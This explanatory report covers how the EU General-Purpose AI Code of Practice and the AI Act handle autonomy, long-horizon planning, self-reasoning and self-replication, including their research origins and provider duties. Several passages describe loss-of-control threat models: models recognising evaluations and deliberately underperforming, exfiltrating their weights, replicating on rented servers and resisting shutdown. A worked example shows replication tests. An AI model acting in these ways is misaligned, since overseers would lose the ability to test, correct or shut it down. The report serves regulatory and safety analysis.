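# Autonomy, long-horizon planning, self-reasoning and self-replication in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

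## Which EU texts name these capabilities, and what do they say?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. The Code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence.

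The Code's Safety and Security chapter, one of three, covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. An appendix to the chapter lists 14 model capabilities as potential sources of these risks. Some, such as offensive cyber capabilities, are familiar from other areas of security. Four of them (operating autonomously, long-horizon planning, self-reasoning and self-replication) came out of research on AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

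### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name (Article 3, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers based outside Europe are also covered. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, mainly on transparency and copyright, but heavier ones apply only to models "with systemic risk".

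Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three features. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and users that depend on the model.

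Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model enters this category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic).

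In *Recital 111* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, the legislators describe training compute as one of several relevant approximations for what a model can do. They count the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as the main training run, and they expect the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference website on the Act, that they had drafted the chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk rules.

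The four capabilities therefore have little effect on whether a model falls under these rules. A model that plans badly and cannot act alone still qualifies if its training was large enough. Article 55 then requires its provider to assess what the model can do.

Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full, gives providers four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources". They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Code adds a list of the "sources" of systemic risk, which the Article lacks.

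### How a voluntary code relates to a binding law

Under Article 55(2), providers can show compliance in three ways. They can rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Once such a standard exists, providers that follow it are presumed to comply as far as it covers their duties. Or they can demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

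A code offers less protection than a standard. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write at the outset that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Commission provides the official copy of the chapter on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. There it writes that the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. It also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes would give them.

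A provider that declines to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 and must assess the sources of systemic risk. It makes no commitment to work from the Code's own list, but it has to persuade the Commission that its alternative is good enough.

### The wording of the four items

The list is in Appendix 1.3 of the chapter, which divides sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group of affordances and other contextual factors. Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are what its tools, access and setting allow it to do. For example, a model might have the capability to copy files to another server, but have so little propensity to do so that it almost never tries without instructions, and lack the affordance because its machine has no network connection.

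Item 5 of Appendix 1.3.1, which covers capabilities, reads in full "capabilities to operate autonomously". It gives no example and does not specify how long a model must work alone or how difficult the work must be. Autonomy also appears in Appendix 1.3.3, which covers affordances and other sources and lists the level of human oversight, with "degree of model autonomy" as an example. The Code therefore treats autonomy as both an ability of the model and a freedom that people grant it. A company can reduce the freedom by requiring human approval for each step, but this does not change the ability.

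Item 7 reads "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". A model can have some of these capabilities without the others. For example, it might predict election results or commodity prices well but be unable to draw up a plan or carry one out. The grammar also leaves it unclear whether "long-horizon" describes only planning or all three activities.

Item 8 covers "capabilities of self-reasoning" and is the only one of the four with examples. They are a model's ability to "reason about itself, its implementation, or environment" and its ability to "know if it is being evaluated". The second is much narrower than the first, and a model could accurately describe its own architecture but not notice that it is being tested. Noticing the test matters more for safety testing, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each.

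Item 10 covers "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". Self-replication means producing another copy of the model, and self-improvement means producing a better one. Modifying the implementation environment means changing the software and settings around the model, which an ordinary coding agent might do by editing a configuration file on the machine where it runs. Item 11, on automating AI research and development, overlaps with self-improvement because a model that can do such research may be able to improve its successors.

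Appendix 1.3 describes its entries as "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources" for identifying risks, so a capability's presence on the list does not mean that it has been found dangerous or banned. But the 14 items follow the word "include", and the chapter's glossary defines "including" and its grammatical variations as introducing a minimum set to which others may be added. On that reading, a signatory can add capabilities to the 14 but cannot leave any out. The examples of self-reasoning follow "e.g.", which has no such definition, so they seem to be illustrations rather than required contents.

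### Loss of control

The four capabilities matter most for loss of control, one of four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Every signatory must identify and analyse all four, regardless of the results of its own process. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They say it may emerge from, among other things, self-reasoning, self-replication and self-improvement, as well as deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and misalignment with human intent or values.

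The factors named for loss of control do not include long-horizon planning, and they include autonomy only in a narrow form, as "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". This is a little odd, because a model would presumably need both planning and autonomy to escape human direction for any length of time. Both capabilities are still relevant, since the drafters wrote that loss of control "may emerge" from the factors they name, and items 5 and 7 remain on the general list of sources. But providers have to make the connection between these two capabilities and loss of control themselves.

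| Capability | Item in Appendix 1.3.1 | Place in the definition of loss of control | Place in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | 5 | Only for creating or improving AI | Recitals 110 and 111; Annex XIII |
| Long-horizon planning | 7 | None | None |
| Self-reasoning | 8 | Listed | None |
| Self-replication | 10 | Listed | Recital 110 |

### What the AI Act itself contains

Of the four terms, autonomy has the most support in the binding law, as the last column of the table indicates. Recital 110, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lists "the level of autonomy of the model" among the conditions that influence systemic risk, along with the model's access to tools and the potential to remove its guardrails. Recital 111 includes a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" among the criteria for designation by the Commission. Recitals explain a law and guide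 its interpretation, but they create no duties. Annex XIII, which contains the designation criteria themselves, is part of the operative law.

In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that annex, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the first criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. Autonomy appears at point (e). In its FAQ, the European Commission writes that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" when it designates a model. Point (e) is the only place where any of the four capabilities can help bring a model under the systemic risk rules.

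In the same answer, which is about AI agents (systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on it), the Commission cites items 5 and 7 of Appendix 1.3.1 as places where the Code deals with autonomous capabilities and agentic use. The Commission therefore seems to regard autonomy and long-horizon planning as belonging together. It also calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

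In the AI Act, only recital 110 mentions self-replication. It refers to risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" and attributes the concern to international approaches. This wording equates self-replication with making copies, which explains more than item 10 of the Code does.

The Act has no counterpart to either self-reasoning or long-horizon planning. The closest passage is again in recital 110, on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A provider or regulator could connect both capabilities to that concern, but the terms come from the Code.

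### Which terms the glossary defines

The glossary of several pages at the end of the chapter's main text has no entry for operating autonomously, long-horizon planning, self-reasoning, self-replication, "capability", "propensity" or "affordance". Article 3 of the Act, whose definitions prevail over the glossary where the two conflict, does not define these terms either. Article 3(1) describes an AI system as operating "with varying levels of autonomy", without explaining what a level is.

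The drafters did define two neighbouring terms. "Deception" covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and the definition gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Knowing that a test is under way is therefore part of item 8, and using that knowledge to evade oversight counts as deception. "(Self-)exfiltration of model weights" means that the model itself or an unauthorised actor accesses the model's weights or transfers them out of secure storage. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Exfiltration overlaps with self-replication, but it also includes theft by a human and cases where a model reads its own weights without permission, even if no second copy ever runs.

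The Code includes a rule for interpreting terms it does not define. If the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories are to interpret it in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk", and to interpret the chapter as a whole in accordance with AI Office guidance. This ties each term to the probability and severity of harm, but does not specify what a model must be able to do before the term applies.

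### Signatories and changes up to December 2026

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller European companies. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies apply Appendix 1.3.1, because the Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

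The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, demand access to models or order a recall began. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave this date in advance, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the change on the day.

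The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, had come into force a week earlier, on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for many high-risk AI systems and new prohibited practices among the main changes. The Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to Article 51, so the compute threshold and the designation route are unchanged. One change that does bear on autonomy is that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider develops both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The same supervisor can therefore oversee an agent product and the model inside it, which makes sense because autonomy depends so much on the software around the model.

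In September 2026, the Commission's page still showed the July 2025 wording of the Code. Official work has begun on interpreting other parts of the text. On 28 October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report applies the usual methods of EU legal interpretation to that commitment, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It is not about the list of capabilities.

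Enforcement now includes questions close to loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

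## Where did the four terms come from?

AI safety researchers were using most of this vocabulary well before work on the Code began in October 2024. "Long-horizon planning" goes back to at least 2023. "Self-reasoning" is newer, and its meaning changed during the drafting. "Self-replication" comes from both safety testing and government policy, and "autonomy" comes at least as much from the AI Act as from alignment research.

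### A 2023 list of dangerous capabilities

The closest forerunner of the Code's list is a table in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023). The 21 researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, wanted developers to test general-purpose models for capabilities that could contribute to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their table lists nine such capabilities, including long-horizon planning, situational awareness, self-proliferation and AI development, as well as more obviously hostile skills such as cyber-offence and weapons acquisition.

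Each row of the table has a description, unlike most entries in the Code. The row on long-horizon planning describes a model that can make plans with many steps that unfold over a long time, or at least depend heavily on one another. The model can plan in many domains, including new ones, without much trial and error, and can adapt to unexpected obstacles or adversaries. The Code adds "forecasting" and "strategising". These may come from the table's row on political strategy, which includes the example of a model that does well in forecasting competitions on global affairs, but this is a guess.

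In the table, situational awareness means that a model can tell whether it is being trained, evaluated or deployed. It also means that the model knows it is a model and knows about itself and its likely surroundings, such as which company trained it, where the servers are and who has administrative access.

Self-proliferation covers much more than a model moving its own code and weights out of storage. The model might also break out of its local environment by exploiting a software vulnerability or getting an engineer to help it illicitly. It might then earn money through crowdwork or ransomware, rent cloud computing and run many other AI systems. AI development, the last of the four, means building new AI systems, adapting existing ones for dangerous tasks or making human developers much more productive. It corresponds most closely to the Code's item 11, on automating AI research and development.

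The table has no row for autonomy. Shevlane and colleagues do not treat it as a separate capability, although several of their descriptions imply it, such as that of a model that earns money and rents servers "independently".

Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, two of Shevlane's co-authors, later helped to lead the drafting of the Code. Bengio chaired Working Group 3 and Anderljung was a vice-chair of Working Group 4, according to the title page of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues. Shevlane and colleagues also separate capabilities from propensities, as the Code does. The behaviours they would look for include power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems, both of which the Code lists as propensities.

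This points to a shared source but does not prove that the drafters copied from the table. Bengio's group worked on technical mitigation and Anderljung's on governance. Working Group 2 was responsible for identifying risks, and neither its chair nor its vice-chairs co-wrote the 2023 paper. The drafters also had nearly 430 submissions from a public consultation, and other organisations were using similar terms by then.

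### Autonomous replication and self-replication

One of those organisations was ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Its early work included tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and METR dates an update on those tests to 17 March 2023.

On its old home page, ARC Evals described "autonomous replication" as a model's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing resources, and use them to make copies of itself. To test for this, the team repeatedly prompted a model for its next action. The model could run code on a remote server, control a browser and reason in writing. One example task was to install the best available open-source language model on a server. Staff carried out an action if it was safe and legal, and otherwise simulated the result. For instance, if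 the model wrote an email, a researcher received it instead of the intended target and replied according to the experiment's instructions.

At the time, even the most capable public models seemed unable to complete fairly basic steps towards replication, though ARC Evals warned that its evaluations were not yet robust. The result is weak evidence about today's models, but a developer who could show that a model was unable to replicate on its own had a simple, testable argument that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. ARC Evals suggested that models able to replicate on their own might have to meet stricter requirements on security, monitoring and alignment.

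*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) extended the concept to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which adds the ability to cope with new challenges "in the wild". Paul Christiano, a co-author, had also worked on the 2023 table. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the company policies METR studied that August used capability thresholds, with autonomous replication among the examples. The Code's first draft came three months later.

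Meanwhile, the shorter word "self-replicate" was appearing in government documents. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments by AI companies to give significant attention in their testing to several kinds of risk, including the capacity of models to "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". Recital 110 of the AI Act uses almost the same words, so the Code's term probably came from these documents at least as much as from ARC Evals.

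The choice of term affects how demanding the capability is. In the policy texts, self-replication seems to require only that a model can copy itself. ARC Evals also required the model to keep itself running and pay for its own computing, which is much harder.

### Self-reasoning

Self-reasoning is not in the 2023 table. In *MISR*, Fronsdal and Lindner (2024) trace the term to work published in 2024 by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who defined it as an agent's ability to "deduce and apply information about itself in service of an objective". Phuong had also co-authored the 2023 table.

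Self-reasoning in Phuong's sense differs from situational awareness because it requires the model to use what it knows. A model that can correctly name the company that trained it, but never uses this fact when working on a task, has some situational awareness but has not shown self-reasoning.

Fronsdal and Lindner say that Phuong's experiments dealt mostly with self-modification, which they kept as one of several categories in their own tests. They also took a broad view of the "self", which includes an agent's source code, configuration, weights, scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory) and relationship to its environment. On this view, an agent that finds and edits a configuration file to make itself respond faster is engaging in self-reasoning, even if it has no human-like self-awareness.

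### Why these abilities worried alignment researchers

Alignment researchers were interested in these four abilities because each, in a different way, reduces people's chances to notice and correct a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend). People have many such chances when the model can do little without human help.

Shevlane and colleagues give situational awareness as their example of a capability that would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. If a model could recognise tests, its good results would be weak evidence about its later behaviour. Fronsdal and Lindner likewise warn that advanced self-reasoning might enable an agent to deceive people or pursue goals at odds with human values.

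Planning would let such a model work towards a distant goal through steps that look harmless one at a time. The 2023 table's description of planning includes adapting to adversaries, and a misaligned model could see the people supervising it as adversaries. Autonomy would remove the need for human help. Beth Barnes, who led the ARC team, agreed in an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* (*Crash Testing GPT-4*) that the team was concerned with models that might try to seize power on their own, as opposed to models that give dangerous information to a human.

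Replication would make mistakes harder to undo, because switching off one copy of a model does not stop the others. ARC Evals argued that if misaligned systems could replicate autonomously and resist shutdown, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage.

All of this depends on the model being misaligned, and a capability test cannot determine whether it is. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed a cautious rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Developers would then need very strong evidence of good behaviour before releasing it.

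This caution is reasonable because a model's intentions are harder to test than its abilities, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. But the rule is a weak guide to how likely harm is, and customers also want planning and autonomy in a useful agent. The rule can also understate the risk. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks, so a poor result on one test is not always reassuring.

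### How the wording changed between drafts

The Code went through three drafts before the final text. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out in November 2024. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

| Capability | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Change in July 2025 |
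|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | "Autonomy", grouped with scalability and adaptability to new tasks | No change | "Autonomy" as a separate item | Becomes "capabilities to operate autonomously" |
| Long-horizon planning | Grouped with forecasting "and" strategising | No change | "And" becomes "or" | None |
| Self-reasoning | "Situational awareness", without explanation | "Self-reasoning": reasoning about and modifying the environment, including self-modification | "Self-reasoning": reasoning about itself, its implementation or environment; knowing if it is under evaluation | None |
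| Self-replication | Grouped with self-improvement and training other models | Adds training and developing itself | Grouped with self-improvement and modifying its own implementation environment | None of substance |

Self-reasoning changed the most. In November the drafters used the older label, "situational awareness", without defining it. A month later, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024) replaced it with "self-reasoning", defined as a model's ability to "reason about and modify the environment". The environment included the model's own implementation, and the ability extended to self-modification. Google DeepMind's researchers had used the term in a similar way. The definition did not mention evaluations, so a model that could recognise every evaluation but never modified anything would not clearly have met it.

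The next version, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), reversed this. In the entry on self-reasoning, it replaced modification with the ability to know whether an evaluation is under way. It put modification of the model's implementation environment in the entry on self-replication. The final text keeps this arrangement. In effect, the drafters restored part of what Shevlane and colleagues had meant by situational awareness under the new name.

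The result is a clearer division between what a model can work out about itself and what it can change. In December, an agent editing its own configuration file would have counted as self-reasoning. Since March, the edit has belonged with self-replication, while the reasoning behind it still counts as self-reasoning. This can easily mislead a provider looking for tests in the research literature, because a test of "self-reasoning" in the DeepMind tradition may largely measure self-modification, which the Code now puts under item 10, and may not examine whether the model recognises evaluations.

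The December wording covered any self-modification, whereas the final text refers to self-improvement and to changes in the "implementation environment". A model that altered its own weights without improving them may not clearly fit either phrase, though a signatory could reasonably include it.

The drafters did not explain the change in detail. In their summary of the March section on sources of risk, they say only that they refined it and added descriptions and examples where needed. Some of the 336 submissions they received on the second draft may have prompted the new wording. They may also have wanted to remove an overlap, because the December list covered self-modification under self-reasoning and a model's ability to "train and develop itself" under self-replication.

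The first two drafts grouped autonomy with scalability and adaptability to new tasks. Point (e) of Annex XIII to the AI Act contains the same three ideas, which suggests that the drafters started from the Act for this term. In March they made adaptability a separate capability and moved scalability to the list of affordances, which left "autonomy" as a one-word entry. The final wording, "capabilities to operate autonomously", at least makes clear that the item concerns the model's ability and not the freedom people grant it.

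The reference to autonomy in the definition of loss of control was also narrowed. The third draft's definition covered capabilities and propensities related to autonomy in general, along with self-reasoning and self-replication. The final text, reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), mentions autonomy only in the context of autonomously creating or improving AI. A late edit therefore created the gap on autonomy that providers now have to fill for themselves. The gap on long-horizon planning was there from the start, as none of the drafts named planning in its description of this risk.

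The drafters also changed how they described the list as a whole. In November its heading was "Dangerous model capabilities", which echoes the 2023 table, although they acknowledged that many of the capabilities were also important for beneficial uses. In December they removed "dangerous" from the heading and wrote that having these capabilities "does not necessarily mean that the model poses systemic risk". An explanatory box added that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but that providers should consider them when analysing risk.

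This remark applies especially to long-horizon planning and autonomy. A model that can manage a software project for several days has both to some degree, and most companies that use it will just want the software. In March the drafters kept the remark below the list, labelled "Potential material for future Recital". Appendix 1 of the final text does not include it.

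## What must a provider do because a capability is on the list?

The Code bans none of the 14 capabilities. Its duties concern the risks that these capabilities can contribute to. A signatory may sell a model that can plan for weeks or copy itself to another server, as long as the signatory has assessed the systemic risks and found them acceptable. But a listed capability affects what the provider must do at several stages.

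Samwald and colleagues set out these stages in the first seven commitments of the Safety and Security chapter. Each signatory writes a Framework, a general document on how it manages systemic risk, and applies it to its models. It runs lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. Before putting the model on the EU market, it must complete a full assessment: identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

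### Identifying the risks

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory draws up its own list of possible risks and looks at the nature and sources of each to decide which are systemic. It then adds the four specified risks, including loss of control, to those it has identified as systemic.

Formally, the list of capabilities is part of the provider's own search for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. For example, a provider might be considering the risk of major accidents in the electricity grid. If its model can both plan over long periods and use software tools, the provider might conclude that this risk is systemic.

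A provider has to assess loss of control even if its model fails every test of all four capabilities.

The definition of loss of control mentions self-reasoning and self-replication, so a provider can hardly analyse the risk without considering them. But the definition omits long-horizon planning and covers autonomy only in part, and the Code contains no separate instruction to examine planning for this risk.

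A provider that ignored planning would still be in a weak position, because under its recitals the chapter should be interpreted to serve the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the AI Office could object only by relying on general standards like this one.

### Scenarios and tests

Measure 2.2 requires providers to develop scenarios describing how each risk might materialise. Their number and level of detail must be "appropriate", and the Code gives no further guidance. For example, in a loss-of-control scenario, a model might notice that nobody is monitoring it, copy its weights to an outside server and keep the copy running. Each step depends on a capability, so the scenario also helps the provider decide what to test. If a provider's scenarios never involve planning, it may not test planning.

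The provider also gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as research literature, incident records and forecasts, and uses it to design the evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires. These evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. They must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and cover the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" as relevant to the risk. The Code does not require a separate test for each of the 14 capabilities.

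Appendix 3 requires the results of these evaluations to be accurate in the test setting (internal validity), a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it (external validity) and reproducible. Testers must also work to bring out the model's full capabilities, which the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, they must match both the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's scenarios and the tools and software that customers are expected to use with it. For example, a company that plans to sell an agent cannot test only a chatbot without tools.

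Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Self-reasoning therefore affects how much they can trust a low score for another capability, such as replication.

For most risks and methods, the drafters consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for the evaluation team's work. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the provider searches early and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. A provider that fails to appoint evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

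### From test results to a decision

The provider must go beyond test scores to estimate risk. Under Measure 3.3, it models how its scenarios could lead to harm, and under Measure 3.4, it estimates how probable and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a single word such as "moderate".

Listed capabilities probably matter most under Measure 4.1. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must set systemic risk tiers, which are levels it uses to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, be defined by the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory may also use propensities or risk estimates, but it cannot base its tiers for loss of control only on the model's good behaviour so far.

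The Code does not specify which capabilities providers must use to define their tiers. One provider could base its tiers for loss of control on self-replication and another on automating AI research, so much depends on each company's own framework. Each provider must justify its choice and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. Reaching a tier is not in itself a breach of the Code.

The provider must also include a safety margin when it applies the tiers. The margin must allow for possible improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, for tests that missed some of what the model can do, and for safeguards that people or the model might circumvent. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

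Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The rule therefore covers even a model kept for the signatory's own staff. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Some security measures apply regardless of the results of replication tests. Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to reduce the risk of a model taking its own weights, for example by running it in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. A signatory that deviates from the listed measures must achieve the same objective another way. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

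The provider records all of this in a Model Report for the AI Office:

- Measure 7.1 requires a general description of the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and of its expected uses.
- Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
- Measure 7.3 requires all relevant evaluation results, an explanation of how the testers obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

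The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The provider can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Aldermoor has trained a model that it wants to sell as a coding agent while keeping the weights private. Aldermoor has built a replication test with four stages. Its testers run each stage 20 times, then ask the model 20 times to complete the whole sequence by itself.

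| Task | Successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Install and run an open-weight model on a rented server | 17 |
| Pay for the server from a funded test account | 14 |
| Open a new cloud account without human help | 3 |
| Copy its own weights out of a mock secure store | 1 |
| Complete all four stages in one run | 0 |

Aldermoor would have had to assess loss of control even without these results, but they help it write realistic scenarios. In its escape scenario, the agent is working on Aldermoor's own servers when it copies its weights to an outside machine and starts a copy that staff cannot find. In its theft scenario, criminals steal the weights, give a copy of the model money and a cloud account, tell it to keep itself running, and later lose control of it.

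The low scores for opening accounts and copying weights give less reason to worry about escape, but not about theft, because in the theft scenario the criminals have already done both for the model. If Aldermoor had written only the escape scenario, its model would have looked much safer. The Code lets the company choose its scenarios, as long as they are appropriate.

Aldermoor's Framework sets three tiers for loss of control:

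- **Tier 1:** the model completes at least two of the four stages in most attempts.
- **Tier 2:** it completes the whole sequence without help in at least 10% of runs.
- **Tier 3:** it does this and also keeps its copies running while staff try to shut them down.

The model has clearly reached Tier 1. It seems to be below Tier 2, because it never completed the whole sequence, but 20 runs are too few to be confident of this. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 runs about 5% of the time (0.86^20). The result is therefore compatible with a success rate above the 10% threshold, which leaves no safety margin.

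The testers improve the agent's software, give it more time and run the whole sequence 100 times. This time it succeeds in three, which puts the true success rate below about 8% (a one-sided 95% confidence bound). This is still under the threshold, but the first round of testing clearly missed some of the model's ability, and better software might bring out more.

Aldermoor decides to apply its Tier 2 safeguards anyway. Another company with the same results might have kept the model at Tier 1, or set the threshold for Tier 2 at 50%. The Code would require that company to justify its decision, but it does not prescribe a threshold, a number of runs or a level of confidence. It does require at least one tier above the model's own, so if a later model reached Tier 3, Aldermoor would have to define a higher one.

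Aldermoor estimates the risk by rating escape as "unlikely" with "high" impact, a format the Code permits. It then disconnects the machines that store the weights from the internet, limits how much data can leave them and requires a human to approve any payment or new account. These safeguards change the model's affordances but not its capability to replicate. Aldermoor must test whether they work, including when someone tries to get around them, and then reassess the risk.

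Requiring approval for payments would not help in the theft scenario, because the criminals would remove the requirement. Aldermoor therefore has to prevent the theft, so it strengthens its cybersecurity before deciding that the overall risk is acceptable. An external evaluator also tests the model.

Aldermoor's Model Report includes the results of both rounds, a description of the improved software and the random samples. It should also include the three successful runs in full, since Measure 7.3 requires any record of a run that materially informs the understanding of a risk. Aldermoor writes that its justification would no longer hold if the success rate rose above 5% or if customers could switch off the approval step.

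Six weeks after the launch, Aldermoor wants to give the agent a long-term memory. If this would materially change what the model can do, Measure 7.6 requires a new full assessment and an updated report before the change reaches customers. If the model ever copied its real weights out of secure storage, Aldermoor would normally have five days after learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office an initial incident report.

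### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A provider does not need to repeat all of this work for every model, because Appendix 2 allows it to compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full assessment, with its Model Report already submitted to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design and capabilities, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

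The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if three conditions hold. First, the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there is no known difference, for example in capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.

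A provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. If the model qualifies for a risk, the provider does not have to use external evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also does not have to make the regular six-monthly update to the Model Report. It still has to identify the risks and write a Model Report, which must explain why the model meets the conditions.

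The exemption is likely to be most useful for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. Aldermoor could probably use it for a reduced version of its coding agent, but not for a successor that replicates more reliably. The condition on benchmarks is harder to apply to self-reasoning, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately score no higher than its predecessor. The provider must use a wide safety margin to allow for measurement error, but it would have to suspect deliberate underperformance before it could allow for it.

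If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the provider has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped.

### Enforcement powers and fines

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 under four articles of the AI Act. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises these articles for a German technology website. The last column shows how they apply to Aldermoor.

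| Article | Power | Possible use against Aldermoor |
|---|---|---|
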